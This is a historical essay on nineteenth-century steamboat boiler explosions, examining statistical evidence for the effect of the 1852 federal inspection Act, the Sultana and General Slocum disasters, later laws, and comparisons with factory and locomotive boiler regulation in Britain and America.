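| 1825–1830 | 32 | 259 | 54 | 433 |
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

The printed traffic table mistakenly repeats the 1828 mileage for 1830. The misprint seems limited to that table. The rates for 1830 fit a total of 148.6 million person-miles, which gives 15 explosions and 171 deaths, while the repeated mileage would give less than one explosion.

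Between 1825 and 1852, explosions per person-mile fell by 90 percent and deaths by 80 percent, before any salaried inspector had examined a boat. At the average rates in the table, the chance of dying in an explosion on a trip from Pittsburgh to New Orleans fell from about one in 2,000 in the 1830s to one in 5,400 between 1839 and 1852, and one in 18,000 after that. These figures do not fit Burke's account of a system that was failing until Congress stepped in.

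Langlois and colleagues also compare steamboats with later forms of transport. American cars killed 182 people per billion vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s, 105 in the mid-1940s and 26 in 1987. By that measure, boiler explosions were about as dangerous as 1940s cars before the 1852 Act and 1980s cars after it. But a car often carries more than one person, so its rate per person-mile would be lower. The steamboat figures also leave out deaths from snags, fires and collisions.

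Railroads in 1900 killed 57 passengers per billion passenger-miles. That figure excludes employees, who died ten times as often as passengers, while the steamboat figures include the crew. These comparisons suggest that explosions were an ordinary risk by the standards of later transport, but they do not show how safe steamboats were overall.

The fall in risk was less steady than the paper's account suggests. From 1833 to 1838 the rate stayed between 20 and 26 explosions per billion person-miles. It dropped suddenly to 10 in 1839, just after a federal law, and stayed between 5 and 15 until 1852. In 1853, just after another federal law, it dropped suddenly to 2, and it never rose above 4.3 in the remaining years.

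### Separating the law from the trend

To find out whether the laws made a difference, Langlois and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors changes a result when the others stay the same. Their factors were the year, the average age of the fleet, the average number of people a boat carried, and a switch for the 1852 Act, set at 0 up to 1852 and at 1 from 1853:

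log(explosions per million person-miles) = constant + a × year + b × log(fleet age) + c × log(people per boat) + d × law

The year is a proxy for gradual improvements, such as better iron and more experienced engineers. The last term shows whether, once the Act was in force, explosions fell below the level predicted from the other factors.

The estimate for *d* was −1.049. Because the equation uses logarithms, the explosion rate after 1852 was e^−1.049, or 0.35, of what it would otherwise have been, a reduction of 65 percent. The estimate for deaths was −1.755, a reduction of 83 percent. Both estimates are rough. Judging by their reported precision, the true reduction could plausibly be from 34 to 81 percent for explosions and from 42 to 95 percent for deaths.

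A similar switch for the 1838 Act never showed a statistically significant effect, so they left it out of their published results. This is surprising given the drop in 1839. A simpler calculation, with only a steady trend and a step after each law, gives a fall of 34 percent after 1838 and 58 percent after 1852. The rates varied so much in the early years that the 1838 fall could easily be chance, but the 1852 fall is unlikely to be.

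Explosions fell by half in 1839, but inspection under the 1838 Act was so weak that it is hard to see how it could have caused the drop. A large fall in explosions after a safety law may therefore have another cause.

Langlois and colleagues partly guarded against this by moving the switch to other years. It had no detectable effect when set at 1848 or 1850, and a weaker effect at 1854 or 1856 than at 1852. The break in the figures therefore comes at about the right time for the Act, and too late for a cause that acted mainly in the 1840s.

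They also ran a regression designed for counts of events. Its printed results make the law's effect on explosions look far more certain than its effect on deaths. This is odd, because there were only 47 explosions after 1852 but 578 deaths. The two columns are probably swapped. Swapped back and read in the usual way, they show 66 percent fewer explosions and 80 percent fewer deaths, which is close to the first method's estimates.

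Another method, the Chow test, checks whether separate equations for the years before and after the law fit the data better than a single equation does. It produces a number, F, which has to exceed a threshold before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the better fit. The paper reports an F of 5.31 against a threshold of 2.71, but its own figures give about 3.9, because the printed formula has a minus sign where there should be a plus. The test also requires comparing the constant term, which lowers F to about 2.9 and the threshold to about 2.6, so the result still passes, but narrowly.

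This test is the weakest part of the evidence. It estimates the later equation from only nine years of data, and it counts 1852 as a year of regulation, although the rules did not take effect on the western rivers until January 1853. The paper is marked as a first draft, which may explain the slips.

The traffic estimates behind these statistics could also be wrong, but the unadjusted number of explosions still fell, from 103 in the eight years up to 1852 to 47 in the eight years after. Reporting probably improved too, since the 1852 Act required inspectors to investigate accidents and crews to report them, and better reporting would have raised the later figures.

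### What would have happened without the law?

Langlois and colleagues then extended the pre-1852 equation to 1860, to estimate how many explosions there would have been if nothing but the old trend had been at work. They give the answer as rates, which the traffic figures turn back into explosions:

| Year | Actual explosions | Expected on the old trend | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 5 | 22 | 77% |
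| 1854 | 10 | 19 | 47% |
| 1855 | 7 | 18 | 61% |
| 1856 | 3 | 17 | 82% |
| 1857 | 4 | 16 | 75% |
| 1858 | 5 | 15 | 68% |
| 1859 | 7 | 13 | 48% |
| 1860 | 6 | 10 | 42% |

There were 47 explosions over the eight years, 64 percent fewer than the roughly 131 projected from the old trend. Explosions killed an average of about 10 people each between 1839 and 1852 and about 12 each afterwards, so the reduction would mean roughly 850 to 1,050 fewer deaths. On this projection, that is the most the Act could have prevented, since the estimate assumes that only the law changed.

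The gap narrowed from 77 percent in 1853 to 42 percent in 1860. This fits Mashaw's reading of the paper, that the Act "merely accelerated" an existing trend. Inspection may have forced owners to make improvements in 1853 that most of them would have made by the 1860s.

But the gap narrowed mainly because the projection fell steeply, from 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 to 3.7 in 1860, while the actual rate stayed between about 1 and 4. A fall of 61 percent in seven years without a new law seems optimistic. The average rate had fallen by only a fifth, from about 10 in 1839–1845 to about 8 in 1846–1852. If the rate had kept falling at that slower pace, the benefit of the Act would have lasted longer than the projection implies. However, the projection for 1853 is higher than the actual rate of 7.9 in 1852, so it slightly exaggerates the first year's gap.

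### Pumps, gauges and owners

Several other changes were making boilers safer at about the same time. The most important was probably the pump with its own engine, which rivermen called the "doctor" because it cured boilers' ills. It spread in the years just before 1852, so it should have reduced explosions before the Act did, and it very likely contributed to the long decline. But it doesn't easily explain the drop from 16 explosions in 1852 to 5 in 1853, unless much of the fleet fitted pumps in a single winter.

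The Act may have led some owners to install doctor pumps, because its rule on boiler water meant that an owner without one had to get one or find some other way to comply. To the extent that this happened, the law worked through the pump, and it makes little sense to credit one over the other.

The same is partly true of gauges. Glass water gauges came into use around 1850 with or without a law. Inventors took out about thirty patents for steam pressure gauges in the 1850s, after almost none before, and Langlois and colleagues accept that the Act sped up the adoption of these gauges. Wrought iron also replaced cast iron for boiler heads around this time, once makers had learned to shape it. The average boat in the western fleet was only three or three and a half years old, so better designs could spread fairly quickly. Even so, improvements that arrived with new boats should have changed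 the figures gradually over several years, but the figures changed abruptly.

Ownership changed even more slowly. Between 1840 and 1860, boats with a single owner rose from 17 to 27 percent of the fleet, and boats with five or more owners fell from 32 to 14 percent. This probably improved safety, since fewer owners meant closer supervision, but the figures don't include 1850, and nothing suggests that ownership changed suddenly in 1853.

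Langlois and colleagues think the spread of research may have mattered more than inspection, but this explanation is harder to assess because their regressions do not test it. No term measures what engineers had read, so any effect of research is mixed in with everything else that improved over time. The switches set at 1848 and 1850 might have picked up a sudden improvement caused by the government's 1849 boiler report, but they did not. Research could still have improved safety gradually, through boilermakers more than through engineers, and the regressions could not separate that from the ordinary trend.

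The equation also can't show which part of the 1852 Act worked. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the hydrostatic test, but the biggest single drop came in 1853, when some inspectors still had no pumps for testing boilers. That August, the engineer who had lobbied for the law wrote in his letter to Scientific American that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since January. He wanted the law to look good, but Denault's count of 10 deaths for the whole year makes the claim believable.

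Something was therefore reducing explosions before the tests were in general use. Licensing, which the boards began at once, and the rules on boiler water are likely causes. Crews may also have been more careful for a while because new officials were around, and some of the drop was surely luck, since explosions doubled to 10 in 1854.

A good engineer did not guarantee safety. On the Hudson in 1853, a flue burst on the steamboat New World and killed seven people, although Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* described the boat's engineer as one of the most experienced and cautious in the country.

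The test had limits even after inspectors began using it. In 1860 the head of a boiler on the H. R. W. Hill gave way near Baton Rouge at a pressure of 120 psi. Steam and water swept over a tier of cotton bales where deck passengers and crew were asleep, and 45 people died. The broken head reportedly showed signs of an old crack. If so, either the boiler had passed a test with the crack already there, or the crack had grown since the last test.

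Comparing passenger boats with freight and towing boats would help to settle how much the Act did. Freight and towing boats were exempt from its main rules but used the same rivers, similar boilers and the same knowledge. If explosions had fallen on passenger boats but continued at the old rate on the exempt boats, inspection would be the obvious explanation. The paper does not separate the two groups.

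### Denault against Denault

Bernhardt seems to contradict this. He reports that Denault's 1993 thesis proved that the inspectors "cannot be shown to have decreased" the rate of deaths and injuries from explosions, and that better knowledge of materials contributed most to the improvement. Yet Denault wrote the 1994 paper with two others, and it used his data and found a large effect.

Part of the conflict comes from Bernhardt's phrasing. Elsewhere he gives a milder version of Denault's view, in which safety regulation "may have been only a contributing factor" alongside stronger boilers, practical experience, and changes in insurance and the law. This version is compatible with the joint paper, which also describes a long decline with many causes and a further drop after 1852. The two works also set different standards of proof. The regressions show that explosions fell sharply below their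 trend when the law took effect, but they cannot rule out the effect of another change in the same year, as the joint paper acknowledges.

Where the two disagree, the joint paper deserves more weight because it is later, it sets out the data and the equations, and the drop it describes is visible in Denault's own yearly counts. The milder conclusion that inspection contributed to the drop along with other things is safe, but the claim that nobody can show any effect is too strong.

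Bernhardt's criticism of Burke is better supported. He argues that histories based on statutes and official reports make the reform look more unified and successful than it was, and that later writers have repeated Burke's account without checking it. The Treasury's letters about missing pumps and disabled alarms support him. They show how badly the system sometimes worked, but not how many boilers burst. An inspector who fails to check half the boats on his river may still prevent explosions on the other half.

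Louis Hunter, a historian of the western rivers, thought the inspectors' reports showed "industry and intelligence" in enforcing the Act. Mashaw also judges the law a success, and thinks it worked because it replaced the threat of punishment after an accident with specific requirements that officials checked beforehand. He notes that some companies with exempt steamships refused to hire engineers without a federal licence, and that people asked the inspectors to examine locomotives and steam engines on land. A correspondent of Scientific American wanted a similar law elsewhere, and recalled three explosions in one week that had killed more than two hundred people. That was probably an exaggeration, since by Denault's count the yearly death toll from explosions on the western rivers exceeded two hundred only three times between 1825 and 1860.

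### Dangers that inspection could not reach

In *Troubled Waters*, a study of the federal programme to clear the rivers, Paskoff (2007) found that hazards in the water caused more steamboat disasters than explosions or anything else. These hazards included shoals, rocks, ice, sunken trees and the wrecks of other steamboats. Boiler inspectors could do nothing about them, though a stronger hull might survive hitting one.

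Clearing the rivers may have reduced explosions too, because engineers had less reason to hold extra steam in reserve in a safer channel. But the government had been removing snags since the 1820s, so this improvement was gradual and does not explain the sudden drop in 1853.

Steamboat accidents still killed 487 people across the country in 1860, according to the inspector's figures and the magazine's later additions. Explosions killed 138 people, fires 41 and collisions 308, including 300 who died when the Lady Elgin sank in Lake Michigan. Scientific American blamed sailing vessels that ran at night without lights. The inspectors had been trying for some time to introduce a system of signals, but they needed an act of Congress to enforce it.

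## What did the Sultana disaster expose, and what changed in 1871?

The deadliest steamboat explosion in American history happened twelve years after the 1852 Act took effect, on a boat that inspectors had just approved. On 12 April 1865 the local board at St. Louis certified that the Sultana, a side-wheeler of 660 tons, could run "without peril to life". At about two in the morning on 27 April, three of its four boilers exploded on the Mississippi seven miles above Memphis. The upper decks collapsed, and within twenty minutes the whole boat was burning. The certificate allowed 376 passengers, but more than 2,000 people were aboard, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps.

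Nobody knows exactly how many died, because the army put the men aboard before it had finished listing them. General William Hoffman, whom the War Department sent to investigate, calculated 1,238 dead from 2,021 people aboard and 783 saved. The customs service at Memphis put the dead at 1,547. Jerry Potter, writing for HistoryNet, thinks both figures are too low, because the officer counting soldiers at the gangplank was away when a trainload of about 400 boarded. He estimates that up to 2,300 people were aboard and more than 1,700 died. Newspapers reported that 786 people were found alive, and one said about 300 of them had since died. With 2,300 aboard, that would make about 1,800 deaths. US Deadly Events' page on the Sultana lists dozens of totals and gives a range of 1,538 to 1,947.

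### The boilers and the patch

J. J. Witzig, the supervising inspector at St. Louis, hurried to Memphis because survivors of steamboat accidents tended to leave as soon as they could, especially those who knew the most. His report, which US Deadly Events reprints, gives the measurements needed to check the certificate. The Sultana's boilers were 46 inches in diameter, with plate 17/48 of an inch thick. Scaled from the 1852 standard of 110 psi for a 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch plate, the limit was:

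110 × (42 ÷ 46) × (17/48 ÷ 1/4) = about 142 psi

The St. Louis board had allowed a working pressure of 145 psi, which required a test at 217.5 psi, but it had tested the boilers at only 210 psi. The shortfall was too small to matter, because at 145 psi the stress in the plate was about 9,400 psi, a third of what a single-riveted seam in good iron could bear. But the rule itself allowed higher pressures than later standards did. In 1909 The Locomotive, a boiler insurer's magazine, published a calculation that even a new shell of this size with double-riveted seams should carry only about 90 psi.

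About ten hours before the boat reached Vicksburg on its way upriver, one of the boilers began to leak. The chief engineer refused to go beyond Vicksburg without a repair. R. G. Taylor, a local boilermaker, found two plates badly bulged and wanted to do more extensive work than J. Cass Mason, the captain and a part-owner, would allow. Mason promised to have both plates replaced at St. Louis, so Taylor cut out a 26-by-11-inch piece and riveted on a quarter-inch-thick patch without first flattening the bulge.

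Witzig calculated that an inspector who saw the repair would have had to cut the working pressure to 100.43 psi, the limit under the 1852 rule for quarter-inch plate. But the Sultana left Vicksburg at its usual speed, so Witzig inferred that it was running at its usual pressure. Sea History (2000) gives the pressure at the moment of the explosion as 135 psi and reports that, by most accounts, the patched boiler exploded first.

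Witzig held the engineer responsible for consenting to the thin patch. But thinness alone is a weak explanation for the failure. Even at 145 psi, the stress in the patch would have been about 13,300 psi, slightly less than a standard boiler had to survive in its yearly test. A sound patch should have held, with a safety margin of about two. The bulge is more suspicious, because boiler plate usually bulges after it has overheated and softened.

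The design of the boilers could explain the overheating. Each of the Sultana's boilers had 24 five-inch flues set in a zigzag instead of the usual two wide ones, and Witzig thought this arrangement unsuited to the Mississippi. Mud settled out of the river water, the crew could hardly clean between the flues, and metal under a layer of mud can overheat even when the boiler is full.

This would help reconcile conflicting testimony. General Cadwallader Washburn, who commanded at Memphis, blamed a lack of water in his *Report of Maj. Gen. Cadwallader C. Washburn*, though he also called the boilers defective. The second engineer, who was on watch, said before he died of his burns that the boilers were full. Hoffman examined a torn piece of boiler that seemed to have been in the fire without water behind it, but the burning wreck could have done that after the explosion, and he reached no firm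 conclusion. Carleton College's *Lack of Punishment and How American Society Remembers this Tragedy* mentions a theory that the crowd made the boat lean and upset the boilers, but Hoffman found no sign that it was leaning at the time.

Hoffman's inquiries also show how slowly the research of the 1830s had spread. Most of the engineers he consulted believed that a boiler with enough water in it could not explode, only split and leak. The Philadelphia quarry experiments had disproved this about thirty years earlier.

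An inspector at Vicksburg would have seen the bulge and could have tested the patch with cold water in an afternoon. But Vicksburg had no local board, and according to Witzig neither did Memphis at the time. The engineers were required to report damage to the inspectors, but the nearest ones on the route were at New Orleans, behind them, and St. Louis, where the captain had promised to finish the repair. The certificate stayed in force, with almost a year left to run. The pressure it allowed was right, or nearly right, for the boilers as they had been on 12 April.

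### The loading at Vicksburg

The Sultana's overcrowding was evident without an inspection. Its certificate set a limit of 376, and several people protested while the soldiers were boarding. Captain William Kerns, the quartermaster in charge of river transport, warned two of his superiors and asked for some of the soldiers to go on the Pauline Carroll, a boat of the same size at the same wharf. The Pauline Carroll left with 17 passengers.

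The officers running the shipment had several reasons for refusing to divide the load. Captain Frederic Speed, who was sending the men from their camp, believed there were at most 1,400. He and Captain George Williams, who was counting them at the wharf, had also heard that agents for other boats were offering bribes, so dividing the load looked like giving in to fraud. Potter suspects corruption on the Sultana's side too. Colonel Reuben Hatch, the chief quartermaster, had promised Mason a full load, and the army had once arrested Hatch for taking bribes. Washburn's commission noted that the government had often carried as many troops on boats no larger, "and with safety". That was probably true, and it would have made the officers less worried about this trip.

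The 1852 Act's penalty for overloading was large enough to deter a captain who expected to pay it. By Hoffman's count, the Sultana carried about 1,560 passengers too many, which at $10 each made a penalty of $15,600, plus the forfeited fares. The army was paying $5 a soldier and $10 an officer, or roughly $9,500 for the whole load. But Mason had little reason to expect a penalty. Witzig wrote that the army had set the passenger limit aside during the war and that "civil officers had to be silent". The practice continued after it was no longer needed.

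The limit also governed how much safety equipment a boat carried. *Sultana Fire* (Voulgaris, 2025) quotes the pilot's testimony that the boat was "fully supplied" with life preservers. It had 76, the same as the number of cabin passengers on its certificate. The 1852 Act let deck passengers have floats instead, so the pilot may have been right about the law, but 76 life preservers were too few for the people in the river.

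Little punishment followed the disaster. Mason died in it. Hoffman called Hatch and Speed the most censurable of the officers, but Hatch never stood trial. The *Report of Brig. Gen. Joseph Holt* describes Speed's court martial for neglect of duty, held at Vicksburg from January to June 1866. The court sentenced Speed to dismissal, but Holt, the army's chief legal officer, reversed the verdict, and Speed left the army honourably. The Sultana's chief engineer lost his licence but was later exonerated.

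### Why did the new law take six years?

Congress acted before 1871. On 25 July 1866, fifteen months after the explosion, it passed *An Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives*, and several of its rules match Witzig's complaints. New boilers on rivers flowing into the Gulf of Mexico had to have at least three inches of water space around every flue. Spaced that way, 24 five-inch flues would take up about four-fifths of the cross-section of a 46-inch boiler and leave too little room for steam, so the rule in effect banned new boilers like the Sultana's on the muddy rivers. No boiler could work above 150 psi. New boilers heated from outside could not have shells thicker than three-tenths of an inch, probably because thick plate over a fire gets hotter on the outside. The Sultana's plate was thicker than this limit.

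The 1866 Act left the inspection system largely unchanged, and the disaster put less pressure on Congress to rebuild it than the death toll would suggest. The Sultana exploded twelve days after Abraham Lincoln died, when newspapers had much other news to cover. The army made the worst decisions, and its officers had ignored an existing law against overcrowding, so a stricter steamboat law was not an obvious remedy.

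The push for the larger reform seems to have come from the Treasury. In 1870 it sent Congress a draft bill, printed as *Security of life on steam vessels*, with a report by an official it called the Chief of Steamboat Inspection, so it apparently had someone coordinating the inspectors before the law created a head for them. *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*, published by the mechanical engineers' society ASME, and Voulgaris both trace the 1871 Act to the Sultana. That link is plausible but looser than the Sultana's link to the 1866 Act, because much of the 1871 Act dealt with problems that inspectors had been reporting to the Treasury since 1853, such as missing test pumps and boards that applied different standards.

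### The law of 1871

President Ulysses S. Grant signed *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life on board* steam vessels on 28 February 1871. It created a supervising inspector-general, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. Under the Secretary of the Treasury, he ran the inspection service and was responsible for "a correct and uniform administration" of the law. He examined the inspectors' reports and accounts and chaired the yearly meeting of the supervising inspectors, who now numbered ten.

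The rules the supervising inspectors made together now had "the force of law" once the Secretary approved them, which ended the old doubts about how far the inspectors' power went. Any safety device the Act required now also needed approval from both the inspectors and the Secretary before it could go on a boat.

The 1871 Act required captains and chief mates to hold licences, like engineers and pilots, which closed a large gap in the 1852 licensing rules. A board could revoke a captain's licence for drunkenness, incapacity or breaking the Act. The manslaughter rule also covered owners, inspectors and any "other public officer" whose fraud or misconduct caused a death. A prosecutor might have tried to use those words against an army quartermaster who knowingly overloaded a boat.

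An act of 1864 brought ferries, tugs and canal boats under federal steamboat law, and the 1866 Act added freight boats. The 1871 Act covered all of these in one law, along with steam yachts and other small craft, but still left out government and foreign vessels. It also extended passenger limits to every passenger steamer except ferries, whatever the length of its route.

Some of the other changes answered complaints from the 1850s:

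- Every steamer had to carry a pump strong enough to test its own boilers, so a captain could no longer escape the test because the inspector had no pump.
- Boilermakers had to use plate stamped with its tensile strength, and inspectors had to have a way of checking the figure.
- New boilers needed a plug of pure tin, which the supervising inspectors had wanted in place of fusible alloy since 1856.
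- A boat that sailed in defiance of a repair order now risked a $500 fine and seizure. Before, its owner had been liable only if the defect hurt someone.
- Members of engineers', pilots' or owners' associations could not be inspectors, a ban that dated from 1866 and ended the engineers' hold on the local boards.

The 1871 Act kept the old standard of 110 psi but added a stricter rule for new boilers, limiting the stress on their plates to a sixth of what would tear them. It also limited shells heated from outside to a thickness of 0.26 inches. Together, these limits allowed about 94 psi in a 46-inch boiler with single-riveted seams and iron that tears at 50,000 psi. The St. Louis board had allowed 145 psi on the Sultana.

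The 1871 Act still required full inspections only once a year. Officers had to report serious damage "at the earliest opportunity", but none of the Act's seven new local boards was at Vicksburg. A captain in Mason's position could still have sailed with a hasty patch, though he would have risked more by doing so.

### The General Slocum

The Service moved from the Treasury to the new Department of Commerce and Labor in 1903. On 15 June 1904 the General Slocum, an excursion steamer, caught fire on the East River in New York with about 1,350 people aboard, most of them women and children on a church outing. About a thousand died. The fire probably started in a storeroom near the bow. The crew had the equipment to fight it, but the hose burst when they turned on the water. The life preservers were thirteen years old. Their canvas tore and the cork inside had crumbled to dust, so some people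 who put them on sank. The lifeboats were stuck in place.

The 1871 Act had required hose that could withstand 100 psi and good-quality life preservers for everyone aboard. An assistant inspector, Henry Lundberg, had passed the General Slocum's equipment on 5 May, less than six weeks before the fire. Cork does not rot to dust in six weeks, so the certificate was already wrong when the inspectors issued it. The Sultana's certificate may well have been accurate when the St. Louis board signed it but no longer accurate two weeks later. An extra inspection at Vicksburg might have saved the Sultana, but the General Slocum would have kept passing if inspectors only counted the life preservers and did not pull at the canvas.

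President Theodore Roosevelt dismissed senior inspectors at New York. Prosecutors failed to convict Lundberg, but the captain, William Van Schaick, served about three and a half years in prison for neglecting fire drills and equipment. George Uhler, who headed the Service, kept his job, and Hoover, his deputy, later credited him with 28 years in it.

According to Voulgaris, the Service had been combined with the Bureau of Navigation by 1936, when Congress reorganised it as the Bureau of Marine Inspection and Navigation and gave it a board to investigate accidents. During the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt transferred the bureau to the Coast Guard. The move became permanent in 1946, 94 years after Congress first put steamboat inspectors on salaries.

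## When does inspection of a spreading technology become politically possible?

Federal steamboat inspectors dealt only with boats, but most boilers were on land. According to *Boiler Explosions*, a November 1869 article in Scientific American, there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water. These stationary boilers burst for much the same reasons as steamboat boilers, yet Congress did not require their inspection. British factory owners also escaped compulsory inspection for most of the century, although Parliament had imposed it on passenger ships. American locomotives came under federal inspection only in 1911. Comparing these cases may help explain the 1852 Act, because the machines were much the same but the laws differed.

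| Boilers | Recorded explosions and deaths | Compulsory inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboats on the western rivers | 151 explosions, 1,557 deaths, 1839–1852 | 1838 (weak), 1852 (strong) |
| British steamers | 23 explosions, 77 deaths, up to about 1839 | 1846 and 1851, for passenger vessels |
| British boilers on land | 483 explosions, 710 deaths, 1860–1869 | 1901 |
| American boilers of all kinds | 170 explosions, 259 deaths, 1880 | For factories, state by state, mostly after 1907 |
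| American locomotives | First death in 1831 | 1911 |

### Factory boilers in Britain

Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980), reports 77 recorded deaths from boiler explosions in the 1830s, 209 in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records and the spread of steam power explain part of the rise, but from about 1840 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of fixed engines. Between 1863 and 1868, explosions killed 390 people, while 244 passengers died on the railways.

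British government inspectors had been visiting textile mills since 1833, but they had no authority over boilers. Until 1882 the only regular official inquiry into an explosion was a coroner's inquest, held only if someone had died. The jurors seldom understood boilers and nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that owners treated these verdicts as permission to keep neglecting their boilers.

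Fairbairn's remedy was private inspection. In January 1855, 271 steam users in and around Manchester founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year per boiler for inspections, and were free to ignore the inspectors' advice. Fairbairn said openly that one purpose was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Insurance companies soon offered cover with inspection, and in 1864 the association had to start guaranteeing the boilers it had inspected.

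The boilers under private inspection had a good safety record, but in 1870 they numbered fewer than 20,000 out of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000, and their owners tended to be the more careful ones. An insurer could refuse to renew a policy but could not shut a boiler down. The chairman of one company told a parliamentary committee that boilers it had rejected stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results.

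A bill of 1869 would have had the Board of Trade, the department that dealt with shipping and railways, set up a register and inspect boilers throughout Great Britain. Directors of one insurance company went to London to lobby MPs, and the sponsors withdrew the bill without a debate. A similar bill failed in 1870 while a select committee of the House of Commons was studying the question. The chairman, John Hick, also sat on the Manchester association's committee, and at least eleven other members of the select committee had backgrounds in manufacturing or trade. Witnesses proposed five schemes, four of them compulsory. The select committee rejected compulsion because it thought preventable explosions were too rare to justify it and feared that owners would become less careful.

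Instead, it wanted the owner of a burst boiler to have to prove that the accident was beyond his control, a rule similar to section 13 of the American Act of 1838. Hick and three other MPs put the main recommendations into a bill in 1871, but Parliament ran out of time. The weaker Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions and allowed the Board of Trade to investigate them, but did not require boilers to be examined before they burst.

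By then the danger was falling. From 1878 to 1885 explosions killed about 41 people a year, down from 71 a year in the 1860s, although boiler use had grown greatly. Bartrip suggests that mild steel, machine riveting and private inspection all helped. Parliament finally required regular examinations of factory boilers, at least every fourteen months, in the Factory and Workshop Act of 1901.

### Factory boilers in America

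The Fulton Cotton Mill in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, had two boilers side by side, each 50 inches in diameter and made of quarter-inch plate. Early on 13 July 1867 one of them exploded and drove the other through the mill wall. Six people died, including a boy of eleven on his first day at work. Winpenny, in *Mill Hands and Boilers*, reconstructs the disaster from the evidence given to the coroner's jury and puts the pressure at between 100 and 115 psi. Under the steamboat rule of 1852, which allowed 110 psi for a new 42-inch boiler of the same plate, the limit would have been:

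110 × (42 ÷ 50) = about 92 psi

The boiler was 17 months old and its builder had already patched it three times. An overseer testified that since the last repair he had been under orders not to let the pressure go above 75 psi. A steamboat inspector would have had good grounds to lower the pressure or refuse a certificate, but no such official had authority over the mill.

The jury sat for nearly two weeks. Some witnesses blamed bad iron, and others blamed low water or thought one boiler had siphoned water from the other. A local professor suggested that nitrous oxide and hydrogen had ignited inside the boiler, more than thirty years after the Philadelphia experiments had discredited the theory of exploding gas. The jurors attributed the explosion to unknown causes and blamed nobody, although one, a lawyer, added that the mill had often overworked its boilers. A Lancaster court later held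 the owners liable. Few injured workers won such cases, partly because an employer could argue that the worker had been careless too.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now HSB, had opened the year before. HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* describes a time when people dismissed explosions as acts of God and factory owners expected to lose a worker or two. The company has an interest in making its founders look far-sighted, but the evidence from Lancaster supports its description fairly well. According to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, Hartford had about 2,500 boilers under its care by April 1869.

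The January 1890 issue of The Locomotive, Hartford's magazine, reports that the company's inspectors had found 8,746 defects, 681 of them dangerous. But boilers of all kinds continued to explode. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reports 170 explosions in 1880, including 47 in sawmills and other woodworking mills. The handbook *Steam* gives 198 for 1887, and Winpenny gives 365 for 1897. These explosion counts are Hartford's own, and without the number of boilers in use they don't show whether an individual boiler was becoming safer.

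States were slow to improve their boiler laws. In March 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and in 1907 the state set up a board to write detailed rules for boilers. Ohio followed in 1911. Boilermakers who sold across state lines now faced different rules in each state, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up a model code in 1914. The code had no legal force until a state or city adopted it, but many did. Engineers and manufacturers therefore wrote much of the law for boilers on land, as Congress had done for steamboats.

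### Locomotives

The Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993) dates the first death of an American railroad worker on the job to 17 June 1831, when the boiler of the Best Friend of Charleston exploded and killed the locomotive's fireman, who had reportedly held down the safety valve. Congress did not order the inspection of locomotive boilers until February 1911, and in 1915 it extended the inspections to the whole locomotive.

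In *Running Out of Steam*, Aldrich (2007) ranks locomotive inspection among the most important federal workplace rules of its time. He finds that inspectors persuaded the railroads to comply by stressing the benefits, and that defects fell sharply through the 1920s. But the improvement was expensive, and it stalled after 1932.

### Seven conditions

Seven conditions might explain why a legislature agrees to inspection. Nearly all of them have exceptions in both directions.

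| Condition | Present without an inspection law | Inspection law without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden public disasters | British factories, 1862 | American locomotives, 1911 |
| Victims who were passengers | American ferries, 1852–1864 | Massachusetts factories, 1907 |
| Agreed cause and cheap test | British factories, 1870 | American steamboats, 1838 |
| Clear legal power | British factories before 1901 | Alabama steamboats, 1826 |
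| Existing licence | American steamboats before 1838 | American locomotives, 1911 |
| Support from part of the industry | American freight boats, 1855–1866 | No clear case; British coal mines, 1842, come closest |
| Weaker law that failed | American state boiler laws, 1869 | American locomotives, 1911 |

The entry for American ferries, tugs and freight boats leaves out the old 1838 inspections, which still applied to them but achieved little.

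### Disasters and victims

Deadly boiler explosions did not bring inspection in Britain. One in 1862 killed 29 people. Another brought down a bobbin factory beside a school while the children were playing outside, killing eight of them. One MP pointed out that there were rows of boilers in the basement of the House of Commons. The United States, however, passed its locomotive inspection law without an explosion as famous as the Moselle's, and locomotive explosions typically killed the few men in or near the cab.

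The number of deaths in each accident may have mattered more than the yearly total. Explosions on the western rivers killed an average of ten people each between 1839 and 1852. British explosions on land in the 1860s and American explosions in 1880 killed about 1.5 each. The American total of 259 deaths in 1880 was higher than the 238 on the western rivers in 1852, though the population had roughly doubled. These later deaths came one or two at a time. When Israel Sheppard's threshing engine blew up and killed him at Grand Forks, Dakota, in October 1889, The Locomotive gave the accident a few lines.

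Kuenker argues that print made steam disasters a national problem for Americans who had never experienced one. A wrecked steamboat gave newspapers a long list of dead from many states, while a burst sawmill boiler was local news. But regulation did not require very deadly explosions, since Parliament regulated British steamers although their explosions had killed only about three people each.

British steamer regulation suggests that legislators cared more about passengers than workers. The first commercial British steamboat ran in 1812. *The Steamboat, Safety and the State*, a chapter in a 2011 book on the early steamship, finds almost no government response to calls for regulation for nearly thirty years. Parliament's *Steam Navigation Act 1846* then set rules for hulls, lifeboats, fire hoses and lights. By February 1848, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, the Board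 of Trade could order inspections of passenger steamboats twice a year. The *Steam Navigation Act 1851* required an engineer to declare that a passenger steamer's machinery was in good condition. The *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* required a yearly survey of passenger steamers carrying more than twelve passengers, but workers beside a factory boiler had no such protection, however many there were.

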